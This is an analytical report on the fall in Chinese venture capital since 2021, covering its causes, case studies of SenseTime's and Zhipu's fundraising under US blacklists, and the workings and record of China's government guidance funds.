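Axios' *China's venture capital collapse* (2024), which draws on PitchBook, reported in September 2024 that Chinese start-ups had raised $26 billion so far that year, down more than 82% from the 2021 peak. That compares part of a year with a whole one, and at the same pace the full-year fall would have been about 75%. Foreign investors supplied 19% of the 2024 money, which leaves about $21 billion from Chinese investors, or $30 billion at a full-year rate. The 2021 peak was about $145 billion. If half of that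 was foreign, Chinese investors put in about $72 billion in 2021 and then cut their own investment by more than half. On that assumption, they widened the gap foreign investors left instead of filling it. The American withdrawal did not necessarily cause this cut, since the same troubles could have discouraged both groups.

Estimates of how far venture capital in China fell vary by database. The investment website Crunchbase counted $33 billion in 2024, which Groenewegen-Lau (2025), in Science Business, compares with $178 billion in the United States. Shanghai DZH's figures imply about twice the Crunchbase total in eight months of 2025. Bauerle Danzman points out that PitchBook searches the web for news, filings and press releases, so it misses unannounced deals.

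Unannounced deals are common in China. Li Jinxiang, the founder of Rhino Data, estimates that only 30% of the Chinese companies that received private investment in 2023 disclosed it. Li told Xu (2024), in *Insiders Deny Report of 98% Dive in Chinese Startups Last Year*, that investors had moved towards manufacturing, energy and healthcare companies, which sell to other businesses and care less about publicity than consumer apps do. A database built from public announcements would show part of that move as a fall in investment.

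Rhino Data found that 12,666 Chinese companies received private investment in 2023, 36% fewer than in 2018. In September 2024 the Financial Times reported a much steeper fall in the number of new Chinese start-ups, from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023, or 98%. That figure is less reliable. It came from the research firm IT Juzi, whose founder replied that the firm selects which companies to include and often adds new ones late, so its count for a recent year doesn't cover all start-ups.

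Chinese data confirm a large fall in investment. *坚守与适变* ("Holding Firm and Adapting") (Ni Zhengdong, 2023) gives annual totals from the research firm Zero2IPO for all Chinese private equity, which includes venture capital and investment in older private companies. Investment fell from 1.42 trillion yuan in 2021 to 0.91 trillion in 2022. Xu reports about 0.2 trillion for the first half of 2024, excluding one unusually large deal. At that rate, the 2024 total would be over 70% below 2021, close to PitchBook's result despite the different coverage.

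Zero2IPO's figures also show that Chinese funds, like dollar funds, had unspent money in 2022. Investment fell by 36% that year, while the amount that funds raised fell by only 2%. Foreign databases give very different fundraising figures. *China's startup scene is dead as investors pull out* (Ma, 2024) cites Preqin data showing that yuan venture funds had raised just $5.38 billion by September 2024, down from a peak of nearly $125 billion in 2017. HongShan's yuan fund alone would account for almost half of the 2024 figure, so Preqin's data probably left out much of the money raised.

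### Why the investors left

The Chinese government began a crackdown on technology companies in 2020. It issued antitrust guidelines for internet platforms in February 2021 and took action against more than two dozen leading companies. The crackdown made Chinese technology start-ups worse investments, because the state might restrict them just as they became profitable.

The crackdown also largely closed the usual way for dollar funds to cash out, which was through US listings. Days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York in the summer of 2021, Chinese regulators opened a cybersecurity investigation and stopped it from registering new users. Didi left the exchange in June 2022. By Navas and Gao's count, about 18 venture-backed Chinese companies a year listed in the United States from 2018 to 2021, but only three did in 2022. The Information reported during the crackdown that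 Americans were still investing in Chinese start-ups, but it had become unclear how they would earn a good return. With few listings, more investors used contract clauses that let them demand their money back, according to Axios.

At the same time, China's economy was weakening. Pandemic lockdowns and a property slump reduced the sales start-ups could expect, whoever owned them. Investors also faced pressure in the United States. In 2023 the House committee was investigating venture firms, and the Teacher Retirement System of Texas and the University of Chicago were among the institutions that announced plans to sell Chinese shares or stop buying them.

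Observers weigh these causes differently. Rhodium emphasizes friction between the two countries and regulatory scrutiny, Bauerle Danzman names both US policy and Beijing's crackdown, and Axios reports that most people blamed Xi Jinping. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of these causes, because they were all at work during the period being compared. There may not even be a correct way to divide the decline among them. If the crackdown alone would have halved American investment, and American pressure alone would also have halved it, together they would leave a quarter, a fall of 75%. Whichever came first would account for 50 percentage points of that fall, and the other for 25. In practice the causes also strengthened each other, since it is easier to persuade a pension fund to leave China when its investments there have stopped paying out.

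In the 2022 retreat, American investors did not leave AI and chips faster than other industries. Deals with American investors fell by 45% both in AI and overall, and by only 9% in chips. If American pressure had driven the retreat, AI and chips should have seen the faster declines, because Washington's concern was AI, chips and quantum computing. Rhodium found that the remaining investors were increasingly avoiding sensitive technologies, but this hardly shows in Navas and Gao's counts until 2023, when AI's share of the deals slipped from 23% to 19%. However, Beijing was promoting chips while punishing internet companies, so Chinese policy may have hidden an American effect.

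Investors from other countries are another useful comparison because Congress had no authority over them. Bauerle Danzman found that the United States still supplied more than half of this kind of foreign investment in China and saw no sign that its position was slipping. If so, other foreign investors must have cut back by roughly as much as the Americans. Some of them manage American money or follow American firms into deals, so they still had some exposure to US pressure. Chinese investors using yuan were much less exposed, and they also cut back.

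These comparisons suggest that Beijing's policies and the weak economy caused most of the decline in 2022. American pressure probably mattered more from 2023 onwards, mainly by discouraging American money from returning to AI and chips when conditions improved. By 2026, Chinese managers were offering Americans parallel structures, which let them invest in non-sensitive industries and opt out of the restricted ones. Bloomberg's *China Venture Capital Boosting Parallel Funds for US Investors* (2026) reports that ZhenFund, an early backer of the AI start-up Manus, put its American investors in a separate vehicle from the others. The rules are clearly having an effect if investors want to return to China but need to avoid particular industries.

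A better study of the harm to start-ups would compare two groups that had similar products, ages and locations in 2021, only one of which had American backers. Both would have gone through the crackdown and the slowdown, so if the American-backed group later fell behind, the loss of those investors would be a more plausible reason. But American funds favoured companies that hoped to list in New York, and those companies suffered most from the Didi affair. To get around this, researchers would need a case where American investors left because of something unrelated to the companies, as the new airline routes were in Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend's study. The House committee's letters might work, since only some investment firms received them, although the committee picked GGV because it had backed so many Chinese AI companies. The researchers would also have to measure technical progress,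 such as how soon each company reached a given level of performance, because funding totals cannot show whether AI development slowed.

### Are yuan funds less patient?

Start-ups might have been worse off even if Chinese money had fully replaced American money. In *Biden's decree zaps lucrative investments in China's chip and AI sectors*, Jiang, Pan and Deng report that some investors said yuan funds could not make up for dollar funds, which are typically willing to wait longer and take bigger risks. The first large Chinese internet companies needed a lot of money before anyone knew whether they would succeed, and they got much of it from dollar funds. Yuan funds preferred industries with slower, steadier growth.

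Navas and Gao describe the same pattern but warn against concluding that dollar funds are simply bolder. Many companies with yuan backing have gone public, though few are famous. They attribute the pattern more to the funds' limited partners. American institutions wanted financial returns and were open to long relationships, while the local governments that invest in yuan funds also have other aims.

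State-backed investors had become much more important by 2024, when they accounted for about 80% of the capital in the market, according to the Financial Times report that Ma summarizes. Some required fund managers to guarantee returns. State venture firms were also trying harder to recover money from start-ups that failed or missed a deadline for going public, and stricter terms could make founders personally liable. One Chinese innovation expert said a fund with ten companies should expect one or two great successes and let the rest fail, but managers now had to explain to the state why they had lost its money. The people quoted were anonymous and many had lost business, so they may have exaggerated. But the incentives they describe discourage ambitious research, because a founder who might have to repay investors personally has good reason to build something safe that sells quickly rather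 than train a large model, which is slow and risky. If Guo and Jiang were right about managers' incentives, the foreign advantage should have faded as private Chinese firms matured, but the growth of state money would tend to preserve it.

Much the same people run HongShan's dollar and yuan funds, so the difference does not come from the managers' skill. Someone familiar with the firm told the Financial Times that the two funds were "very different animals under the same leadership". The restrictions on American limited partners had made the dollar fund more cautious about sensitive industries, while the yuan fund could invest in them more easily. A chip designer seeking a backer willing to take risks in 2024 might well have done better with the yuan fund.

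The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) reports on the venture and private equity deals it helped close in 2025. The number of deals rose, and 41% were at the earliest stages, so investors were still backing unproven companies. But the average investment was the smallest in nine years. Small investments can support many start-ups without giving any of them enough to train a frontier model. Nearly half of the firm's deals involved companies with purely Chinese ownership. About a third used a parent company registered abroad, a structure foreign investors usually prefer, and this share had grown over two years. Han Kun's clients may not be typical, but dollar investment had clearly not disappeared.

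Those who think China can manage without dollar funds point to AI funding, which had revived by 2026. *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng, 2026) reports that AI accounts for a growing share of Chinese venture capital, though the total remains below its 2021 peak. Most of this recovery happened while dollar funds were raising very little. But in July 2025, China Daily's *Dollar funds driving China VC charge* reported that at least six established Chinese venture firms were trying to raise more than $2 billion between them in new dollar funds. By then DeepSeek, financed by a Chinese hedge fund, had already shown what a Chinese AI company could do.

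Groenewegen-Lau still thinks the loss of foreign investors and their advice on growth has cost China new technology giants. In 2024, about two Chinese start-ups a month reached a valuation of $1 billion, 40% of the American rate. But valuation is a poor measure of technology and depends partly on how much money investors have. The revival does not refute his view, because it mainly shows that companies can raise money once AI looks promising. Patient investors matter most before that point, and a start-up that failed to find one in 2022 or 2023 may have closed without appearing in any database.

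## SenseTime and Zhipu: two companies that raised money while blacklisted

SenseTime, a Chinese facial-recognition company, suddenly lost the American buyers in its Hong Kong share offering in December 2021, when the US government put it on an investment blacklist. Market totals cannot show how such a loss affects one company. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, develops large language models and had less American money to lose. It has been on a US export blacklist since January 2025, and it raised about $9.6 billion in Hong Kong between January and September 2026.

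In 2021, the Treasury Department added SenseTime to a blacklist that bars Americans from buying the publicly traded shares of the companies it names. In 2025, the Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology such as advanced chips but does not ban investment. SenseTime had already been on the Entity List since October 2019, according to Caixin Global, so any trouble it has had buying American chips comes from export controls, not the investment ban.

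### SenseTime's offering in December 2021

SenseTime published its prospectus on 7 December 2021, offering 1.5 billion shares at HK$3.85 to HK$3.99 each, worth up to $767 million. It had hoped to raise $2 billion but cut the target earlier in the year, according to a Reuters story in The Financial Express. Nine cornerstone investors, who commit before an offering to invest a fixed sum at the final price, had pledged $450 million.

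SenseTime was due to set its IPO price on Friday 10 December. News reports the night before that Washington was about to penalize the company upset the timetable, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI group SenseTime postpones IPO following US sanctions*. Treasury added SenseTime to its blacklist that Friday, accusing it of developing software that could determine a person's ethnicity, with a particular focus on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. By then the public had applied for several times as many shares as SenseTime had set aside for small investors, The Standard's *SenseTime sale on hold amid US ban* reports.

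On 13 December, SenseTime postponed the listing and promised to refund applicants. It reopened the offering on 20 December with the same number of shares and price range but a different group of cornerstone investors. Orders closed on 23 December. On 29 December it announced a price of HK$3.85, the bottom of the range, and trading began the next day, 13 days later than first planned. The offering raised about $740 million before costs.

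Treasury's ban named SenseTime Group Limited, a subsidiary with no traded shares, rather than its parent, SenseTime Group Inc., which was making the offering. In the supplemental prospectus of 20 December, SenseTime reported its American lawyers' view that Americans could still legally buy the parent's shares. The first version of the offering had been open to large American institutions, but SenseTime now excluded all Americans because US rules were still changing. The lawyers also thought existing American shareholders could keep their stakes. *SenseTime postpones its Hong Kong IPO after Washington blocked U.S. investment* (Lau, 2021) lists Fidelity and Qualcomm among those shareholders.

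### Who replaced the investors that left

The original prospectus's chapter on *Cornerstone Investors* and the supplemental prospectus give each investor's pledge before and after the ban.

| Cornerstone investor | Pledge on 7 December ($ million) | Pledge on 20 December ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-Ownership Reform Fund (central government) | 200 | 200 |
| Guosheng (Shanghai government) | 20 | 72.5 |
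| Shanghai AI Fund (Shanghai government) | 5 | 6 |
| SAIC Motor (carmaker) | 30 | 30 |
| Pleiad | 50 | – |
| Focustar | 50 | – |
| Hel Ved | 35 | – |
| WT | 30 | – |
| GF Fund | 30 | – |
| Xuhui Capital (state-backed, Shanghai) | – | 150 |
| Guotai Junan (brokerage) | – | 38 |
| Three smaller investors | – | 15.1 |
| Total | 450 | 511.6 |

Five cornerstone investors withdrew, along with their $195 million in pledges. Five new ones pledged $203.1 million and two existing ones added $53.5 million, for a total of $256.6 million, or about 132% of the amount lost.

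This calculation does not quite show how much American money was replaced, because the investors that left do not seem to have been American firms. Pleiad and WT were fund managers in Hong Kong, and GF Fund is a large Chinese fund manager. Some of them may have managed money for American clients, which would have given them a reason to leave. WT's clients included pension funds. The calculation also leaves out any American institutions that would have bought shares without pledging to do so in advance.

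The whole offering, which includes those institutions, gives a lower bound on how much of the lost investment other buyers replaced. If SenseTime would have sold at the top price without the ban, the ban cost it $27 million, or 3.5% of the offering. It lost at least $195 million from the five cornerstone investors, so other buyers replaced at least 86% of the lost investment. If SenseTime would have sold at the bottom price anyway, they replaced all of it.

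Three Shanghai state investors, Xuhui Capital, Guosheng and the Shanghai AI Fund, supplied $203.5 million of the $256.6 million in new pledges. Together with the central government's fund, they accounted for half of the cornerstone money before the ban and 84% after it. The larger pledges also made the sale easier, because other investors had to buy only about $229 million of shares at the final price, compared with $290 million under the original plan.

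Within ten days of the ban, enough Chinese money was available to rescue SenseTime's offering. But the company was Asia's largest AI company by revenue, according to *SenseTime Revives Hong Kong IPO, Sheds Overseas Cornerstone Investors* (Wei, 2021), and Shanghai's government had already agreed to invest in it. A small start-up that lost an American backer could not count on a similar rescue.

The episode also provides little evidence about intangible benefits, such as investors' advice. No cornerstone investor, old or new, received a seat on the board, and fund managers that buy listed shares rarely advise the companies they own. SenseTime probably lost no useful advice when a culture and tourism company from the city of Taizhou, one of the smaller new investors, replaced Pleiad. Its venture investors had come in years earlier, and SenseTime kept what it had learned from them despite the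 ban.

### SenseTime after the ban

SenseTime has kept raising money since it listed, but on worse terms. In December 2024 it sold new shares at HK$1.50 each, according to Liao's *SenseTime Seeks Over USD359 Million From Second Share Sale in Six Months*. That was 61% below its 2021 listing price, so SenseTime had to issue about two and a half times as many shares to raise the same sum. In April 2026 it raised another $412 million at about HK$1.90 a share, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. These two sales and two others, one in June 2024 and one at HK$1.80 a share, brought in about $1.4 billion in total, nearly twice as much as the listing. But the company was worth about $10 billion in April 2026, down from $16 billion when it listed.

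The ban may have lowered the share price by shrinking the pool of buyers. But SenseTime's older business was also shrinking. In the first half of 2021, the company earned 1.65 billion yuan in revenue, mostly from image recognition. In the first half of 2026, it earned 2.91 billion, including 2.33 billion from generative AI, according to SenseTime (2026). Everything else brought in less than 0.6 billion, about a third of the 2021 total. SenseTime may have moved some older products into the generative AI category, which would exaggerate the decline. Even so, a ban on American shareholders is a poor explanation for the decline, since Chinese customers could still buy the software.

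Many customers were also slow to pay. In August 2026 the Chinese business magazine Caixin reported that customers had owed SenseTime 3.26 billion yuan for more than three years. That is more than the company's revenue for the first half of the year, and about 70% of what it received from its listing after costs. Collecting these debts would have brought in far more than the $27 million that the ban may have cost the offering. The ban could have cost SenseTime more by lowering the price of shares it sold later, but nobody can separate the ban's effect on the price from that of weak revenue.

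SenseTime reported a profit of 620 million yuan for the first half of 2026, its first as a listed company. According to DoNews, much of that came from a rise in the value of its spin-offs and investments, and on the company's adjusted measure it still lost 386 million yuan. Its technology is competitive in some areas. In November 2026 SenseTime reported that its image generator ranked behind only OpenAI's GPT Image 2 series on DesignArena, a public leaderboard. But the company has lost the standing it had in 2021. Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) examines China's leading independent model developers and concentrates on DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot. SenseTime had built its business on facial recognition, and it was probably hurt more when customers and investors turned to language models after 2022 than by the loss of American shareholders.

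### Zhipu's backers and its listing

Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019. KrASIA reports that its shareholders include funds backed by the Beijing and Shanghai city governments. Caproasia also lists the Chinese technology companies Alibaba, Ant Group, Tencent, Meituan and Xiaomi, along with HongShan and Prosperity7, the venture arm of the Saudi oil company Aramco. None of these is an American firm, although HongShan manages some American money. Zhipu is therefore a better test of whether a leading AI developer can do without American investors than of how quickly other investors can replace them.

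The Commerce Department added Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025, citing its contribution to China's military modernization. Over the next six months, Zhipu spent 1.15 billion yuan on computing services, six times its revenue, according to Caixin Global (2026). Despite the export restrictions, it could still use its money to rent computing power. But it lost 4.72 billion yuan in 2025 and ended the year with about 2.3 billion in cash, enough for about six months at that rate if its losses roughly matched its cash spending.

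China's securities regulator delayed Zhipu's effort to raise more money. Zhipu began preparing for a Shanghai listing in April 2025 but switched to Hong Kong by mid-December after the regulator failed to respond to its proposal. It listed there on 8 January 2026, raising HK$4.35 billion (about $560 million). According to Jiemian's *China's Zhipu AI debuts in Hong Kong*, eleven cornerstone investors supplied almost 70% of the money, about the same share as in SenseTime's relaunched offering. One of them, GF Fund, had dropped out of SenseTime's. Zhipu could probably have managed with fewer cornerstone pledges, since small investors applied for more than a thousand times as many shares as were available to them.

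Zhipu later raised much larger sums. In July 2026 it sold new shares for HK$31.41 billion, about $4 billion, according to Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm that worked on the deal. In September it raised another HK$39.3 billion, about $5 billion, from shares and convertible bonds, loans that the lender can exchange for shares. It also plans to raise 15 billion yuan, about $2.2 billion, by listing in Shanghai. Caijing's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026) reports that 12 billion yuan of this would go to developing its main models, and that preparations for the listing had reached their final review by June.

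A soaring share price made these sums possible. Zhipu's shares rose from HK$116.20 at listing to a peak of HK$2,980 on 26 June, then fell to HK$740 by mid-September, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026). At the listing price, Zhipu would have had to issue about 270 million new shares in the July sale, more than half the number that already existed. Dina (2026), in *Zhipu share sale*, linked the fundraising opportunity partly to the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which left a gap for competitors, so a company that needed money in a worse year could not rely on similar conditions.

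Zhipu may also have to repay some of the new money soon. The September bonds, worth 20.14 billion yuan, pay no interest but fall due in 2027, according to Caixin's *智谱融资393亿港元 7月以来第二次募资* (2026). Lenders can take shares instead of repayment, but if the share price is too low for them to want to, Zhipu will owe them nearly 28 times its 2025 revenue. Shares sold to a venture fund have no repayment deadline unless the contract sets one.

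Some of the buyers of Zhipu's Hong Kong shares may have been American. The Entity List does not stop Americans from buying them, and the outbound investment rules largely exempt publicly traded shares. Zhipu's success in Hong Kong is therefore weak evidence that China can do without American money.

### Zhipu's models since the blacklisting

Zhipu has continued to release better models, launching GLM-4.5 in 2025 and reaching GLM-5.3 by August 2026. Customers are also using them much more, and Caijing reports that annualized revenue from Zhipu's service for developers grew sixtyfold to about 1.7 billion yuan. The blacklisting did not stop Zhipu's progress. It may have slowed it, but we can't know how Zhipu would have done otherwise.

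Zhipu's technical choices may reflect its limited access to American chips. According to Huxiu, Zhipu built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved it with more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, while Moonshot trained a much larger base model. Huxiu notes that larger models need more computing power and are harder to adapt to Chinese chips, which matters to Zhipu because many of its customers run its models on their own machines. But a smaller model is also cheaper to run, so Zhipu might have made the same choice with unlimited access to American chips.

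TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026) reports that Zhipu intends to spend the September money on its next generation of models. Zhipu is also building a data centre that will use about a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. It has raised about $9 billion since July, so it can afford many chips, but the Entity List still limits which ones it can buy.

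## Government guidance funds as a replacement for private investors

SenseTime and Zhipu could sell shares on a stock exchange, but a younger start-up that loses its American backers has to find other private investors or turn to the Chinese state. One of the main ways the state invests in such companies is through guidance funds, which are run by central, provincial and city governments. These funds put public money into favoured industries and try to attract private money. Anyone who expects the state to make up for lost American investment is largely counting on them.

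### How a guidance fund works

A government first chooses a purpose and a target size for the fund. It typically puts in 20% to 30% of the money itself, according to Arnold, and raises the rest from what officials call "social capital", which includes state-owned companies and state banks as well as private investors. To attract these investors, the government may give up some of its own returns or agree to absorb their losses.

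According to *Coming to the Rescue* (Chen, Gong and Li, 2022), a guidance fund usually becomes a limited partner in new venture funds, alongside other investors, while existing venture firms manage these funds and choose the start-ups. In the 187 local policy documents the researchers collected, most limits on the government's share of a venture fund were between 20% and 30%.

Unlike an ordinary limited partner, a guidance fund sets conditions on what the managers may invest in. Local governments usually set more conditions than the central government does, as three examples from Chen and colleagues illustrate.

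| Condition | China SME Development Fund (central) | Shenzhen Government Guidance Fund | Chongqing Industry Guidance Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the venture fund must register | Anywhere | Shenzhen | Chongqing |
| Minimum share invested locally | None | 60% | 80% |
| Industries | Any | Those the city supports | Those the city supports |
| Minimum share for younger companies | 60% | 60% | None |
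| Maximum government share | 30% | 25% or 30% | 33% |
| Government approves deals and can veto them | No | Yes | Yes |

A venture fund of 1 billion yuan that took money from Chongqing would have to invest at least 800 million yuan there, leaving at most 200 million for start-ups in Beijing, however promising they were. The government can also end the arrangement if a venture fund makes no investment within six months or a year, breaks the policy conditions, or attracts too little money from other investors.

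When the venture fund sells its shares in a start-up, the guidance fund takes its part of the proceeds. The partnership agreement should specify when and how the government exits. If it does not, guidelines from the General Office of the State Council (2025), China's cabinet office, call for a formal valuation and a market price.

### How much money the funds have

China had more than 1,600 guidance funds at the end of 2018, with 4.05 trillion yuan in capital. By early 2020, Arnold reported, officials had set up 1,741 funds with a combined target of 11 trillion yuan ($1.55 trillion). The funds had raised 4.76 trillion yuan ($672 billion), or 43% of the target. Companies received less than that, because many funds could not find suitable investments and left money in the bank.

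Still, $672 billion is more than 40 times the $14.4 billion that Americans invested in Chinese start-ups in 2018, by Rhodium's count. The larger sum built up over many years, and not all of it was for start-ups. The cabinet guidelines distinguish venture capital funds from industry funds, which also modernize older industries and fill gaps in supply chains. But the sums are large enough that a shortage of public money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to replacing American investors.

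*Balancing Safety, Returns, and Local Economic Benefits* (Yue, 2025) reports that government funds supply more than 80% of the money invested in unlisted companies. That is close to the Financial Times' figure for 2024, and it might suggest that the state quickly stepped in as dollar funds left.

But the state already dominated Chinese investment before then, when dollar funds were still active in the country. *Investing with the Government* (Colonnelli, Li and Liu, 2023) examined the ownership of 7,974 domestic limited partners. About half had a state shareholder, and these invested an average of $99 million each between 2015 and 2019, compared with $16 million for the rest. Those averages imply that state-linked institutions provided over four-fifths of domestic institutional money. The paper counts an institution as state-linked even if the state owned only a small part of it, so the true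 public share was lower.

Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026), in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, find that government venture investment has grown rapidly since 2014 and attribute this growth to a reform of China's budget law. Arnold also lists new limits on other kinds of local spending among the causes of the boom between 2015 and 2018. Local governments therefore had their own reasons to set up funds, which had little to do with American investors, and the funds may not expand just because those investors leave.

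### What government-backed funds did in the trade war

Chen and colleagues studied how government-backed funds behave when private investors pull back. Between July 2018 and September 2019, the United States imposed four rounds of tariffs on Chinese goods. The researchers split 29 manufacturing industries into more and less exposed groups, based on the size of the tariffs relative to each industry's total exports. Industries such as cars, machinery and electronics were more exposed than textiles or drugs.

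They then followed 5,518 yuan funds that had invested in manufacturing. They classed the 1,637 funds in which the government held at least 20% as government-backed, and the other 3,881 as independent. For every quarter from 2017 to 2019, they recorded whether each fund had invested in each group of industries. Investment in the two groups of industries had followed similar trends before the tariffs, so a larger fall in the more exposed group afterwards would probably be due to the tariffs.

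The chance that an independent fund would invest in the more exposed industries in a given quarter fell by 2.1 to 2.2 percentage points relative to the less exposed ones, a large drop given an average chance of only about 2.6%. For government-backed funds, the fall was 0.3 to 0.6 points against an average of just under 4%, and the researchers could not distinguish it from zero. These figures come from the draft's table of results, and Chen and colleagues repeated them in later conference slides. The draft's introduction gives somewhat larger falls of 2.3 to 2.4 points for independent funds and 0.7 for government-backed ones.

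Chen and colleagues conclude that policy guided the government-backed funds more than profit did. The chance of a stock market listing fell by similar amounts for companies with either kind of backer, yet only the independent funds clearly pulled back, so lower expected profits do not explain the difference. Before the tariffs, one central government fund had put 80% of its manufacturing investments into chemicals and drugs. It then switched to electric motors and industrial machinery, which the tariffs had hit.

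However, government-backed funds did not replace the investment that independent funds withdrew. They would have had to invest more in the exposed industries than before, and at best they kept investing at about the same rate. The replacement rate was therefore close to zero by number of investments, though the study does not measure the sums involved. Government-backed funds did keep the total from falling further.

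Government-backed funds' chance of making a first investment in a start-up in the exposed industries also fell by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%. Their follow-on investments, in companies that already had venture backing, held steady. A founder in an exposed industry looking for a first backer in 2019 therefore had fewer funds to turn to, both independent and government-backed.

Companies that already had a backer did better. The tariffs raised exposed companies' chance of a follow-on investment from a government-backed fund by 2.6 percentage points relative to less exposed ones, compared with an average of 10.6%. Such investments still became rarer everywhere, with the chance falling by about 8 points in the more exposed industries and 11 in the less exposed ones. Government-backed funds also favoured inventive companies. A company with twice as many earlier patent applications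 gained an estimated further 3.6 points, and this effect came from local government funds rather than central ones.

Government money may have influenced start-ups that never received it. Exposed companies applied for more patents after the tariffs if government-backed funds had previously been more active in their area. A one-standard-deviation increase in that earlier activity was associated with 3.6% more applications. The effect was 5.4% for companies with independent investors and disappeared for those that already had a government-backed investor. Chen and colleagues suggest that start-ups were competing to impress the remaining investors, but acknowledge that some may have done so with patents of little value.

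These figures come from a January 2022 draft. The *Journal of Development Economics* has since published the study, and the abstract reproduced in Renmin University of China's *RUC School of Economics lecturer publishes collaborative paper in JDE* (2025) keeps the main conclusions.

The trade war is an imperfect guide to an investment ban. Tariffs reduce a company's sales, whereas a ban removes an investor but leaves the company's customers in place. Private Chinese investors should therefore be more willing to step in after a ban than after tariffs, so the study may overstate how hard replacement would be. But the study excluded dollar funds, so it could not test whether government-backed funds do what foreign investors did. The companies were also quite unlike AI start-ups, since all were manufacturers, their average age was 13.5 years, and more than half had applied for no patents in the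 18 months before the study period.

Beijing had also promised to support many of the exposed industries in Made in China 2025, its plan for high-tech manufacturing. Government-backed funds may have kept investing because of that plan rather than because private investors had left. This weakens the study as evidence about industries in general, but less so as evidence about AI and chips, which Beijing also wants to support.

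### Do good managers want state money?

A guidance fund relies on venture firms to choose companies well, and the best firms can often turn down its money. To test whether they would want to, Colonnelli and colleagues worked with the research firm Zero2IPO in late 2019 to survey 688 fund management firms, which together managed nearly $1 trillion. The firms rated 20 hypothetical limited partners on a scale from 1 to 10. They had a reason to answer honestly, because Zero2IPO promised to use the ratings to introduce them to real investors.

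The researchers randomly varied the investors' size, location and other traits, including whether they had government ties, so that a manager's preference for large investors, for example, would not be mistaken for a preference for the state. On average, government ties lowered an investor's rating by 0.11 points on a ten-point scale, which is a small effect. The researchers calculate that a typical manager would give up nearly $70 million of potential investment to avoid such an investor, but that figure depends on how much more the managers liked investors that had already committed large sums.

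The average also covers large differences between levels of government. Investors lost 0.33 points for ties to the central government and 0.11 for provincial ties, while managers showed no dislike of local governments. Local governments had set up about 1,300 guidance funds by mid-2019, most of the total, so the main finding does not apply to most guidance funds. A city can help a start-up with permits and taxes, which seems to make up for the trouble of dealing with officials.

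The dislike came entirely from private managers and was strongest among the best performers. In a 2021 follow-up survey of 361 managers, the main complaint was political interference in investment decisions, according to *Do China's Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI. Managers also complained of changing policies and unprofessional staff. They were less bothered by state investors' attitude to risk or short time horizons, even though critics of guidance funds often emphasize both.

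These preferences date from when a successful manager could still raise dollars. That has since become much harder, so many managers who dislike state money have probably had to take it. This gives guidance funds access to better managers than before, but does not reduce the interference those managers objected to.

State investors also tend to choose state-owned managers, whose funds earn less. Colonnelli and colleagues found these partnerships 1.6 times as often as expected by chance. The typical annual return was 23% for managers with some state ownership and 31% for the rest. Managers reported these returns themselves, and a fund with a public purpose may accept a lower return to achieve it, so the gap is only weak evidence that state investors choose poorly.

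Arnold describes more obvious failures. Governments often put inexperienced and overly cautious officials in charge, or hired managers with little incentive to do well. Many funds pursued the same industries, and one province in western China had several funds for biotechnology and drugs alone. An official complained in 2016 that "every province is blindly trying to create such an industry". Arnold still thought that guidance funds were probably better than the cash handouts and state ownership they partly replaced, and that China might make progress with them despite the waste.

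He also cites some evidence that the funds crowd out private investors. In AI, the opposite seems to happen at least sometimes. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, find that private funds follow government ones into Chinese AI companies, especially when a company's hometown government has invested in it directly and the company had looked weak beforehand. This may be because the local government knows things about the company that outsiders don't, or because private investors expect it to protect a company it has funded.

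### Buy-back clauses

A buy-back clause lets an investor make a company buy back its shares for the amount invested, usually with interest, if the company misses a target such as listing by a certain date. Some contracts make the founder personally liable if the company cannot pay. Suppose a fund invests 20 million yuan on condition that the company lists within five years or repays the money with 8% annual interest. If the company fails to list, it owes about 29 million yuan and has probably already spent the original 20 million.

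Such a clause makes an equity investment more like a loan. The fund keeps its share of the profit if the company succeeds, but the founder bears much of the loss if it fails. This protects officials who may have to answer for each loss of public money.

By 2024, state venture firms had become stricter about recovering their money, but other investors were also using buy-back clauses more, so the problem is not limited to state money. The problem may also ease when the stock market improves, since a company that lists on time has nothing to repay. The Financial Times and Axios reported these trends but did not establish how many founders have had to pay. Founders can become more cautious even if they are never sued.

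### The 2025 rules and the national fund

In January 2025 the General Office of the State Council issued guidelines telling governments to make their funds act more like venture investors. The guidelines ask venture capital funds to concentrate on young, small companies and on technology that takes a long time to develop. Governments may provide a larger share of these funds' money, let them run for longer and wait longer before judging their results. Evaluators should not judge a fund by the profit or loss of a single investment or a single year. The guidelines also encourage governments to protect managers from blame if they followed the rules and took proper care.

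The guidelines forbid governments to set up funds to lure companies from elsewhere, and encourage them to reduce or drop local investment quotas. Under the guidelines, governments should in principle choose fund managers through a competitive market process. These measures address problems that Arnold and the managers raised.

Much of this is only encouragement, however. A city may keep its local quota, and has good reason to, because it wants jobs and tax revenue in return for its money. A manager who loses public money still has to trust that a later investigator will consider the decision careful. The provisions on failure protect managers, and neither they nor the provisions on exits stop a fund from using a buy-back clause against a founder. Founders, who take the greatest risk in an early-stage company, therefore remain about as exposed as before.

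More rules followed in January 2026. Yicai's *China Issues First National Framework for Gov't Investment Funds* describes 14 measures on where and how the funds should invest and who should manage them. According to Science and Technology Daily (2026), national funds should work on technological bottlenecks, while local funds' priorities should include industrial upgrading, small private companies and technology start-ups.

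The government will also evaluate the funds every year and base 60% of each score on how well the fund follows policy, according to Caixin Global's *China overhauls state investment rules in push for tech efficiency* (2026). This could help a fund that lost money on a worthwhile AI project, because financial results count for less than half. But a fund can also follow policy by investing in a large, established AI company, which is much safer than backing a new one. Unless evaluators specifically reward early investments, cautious managers will probably choose established companies.

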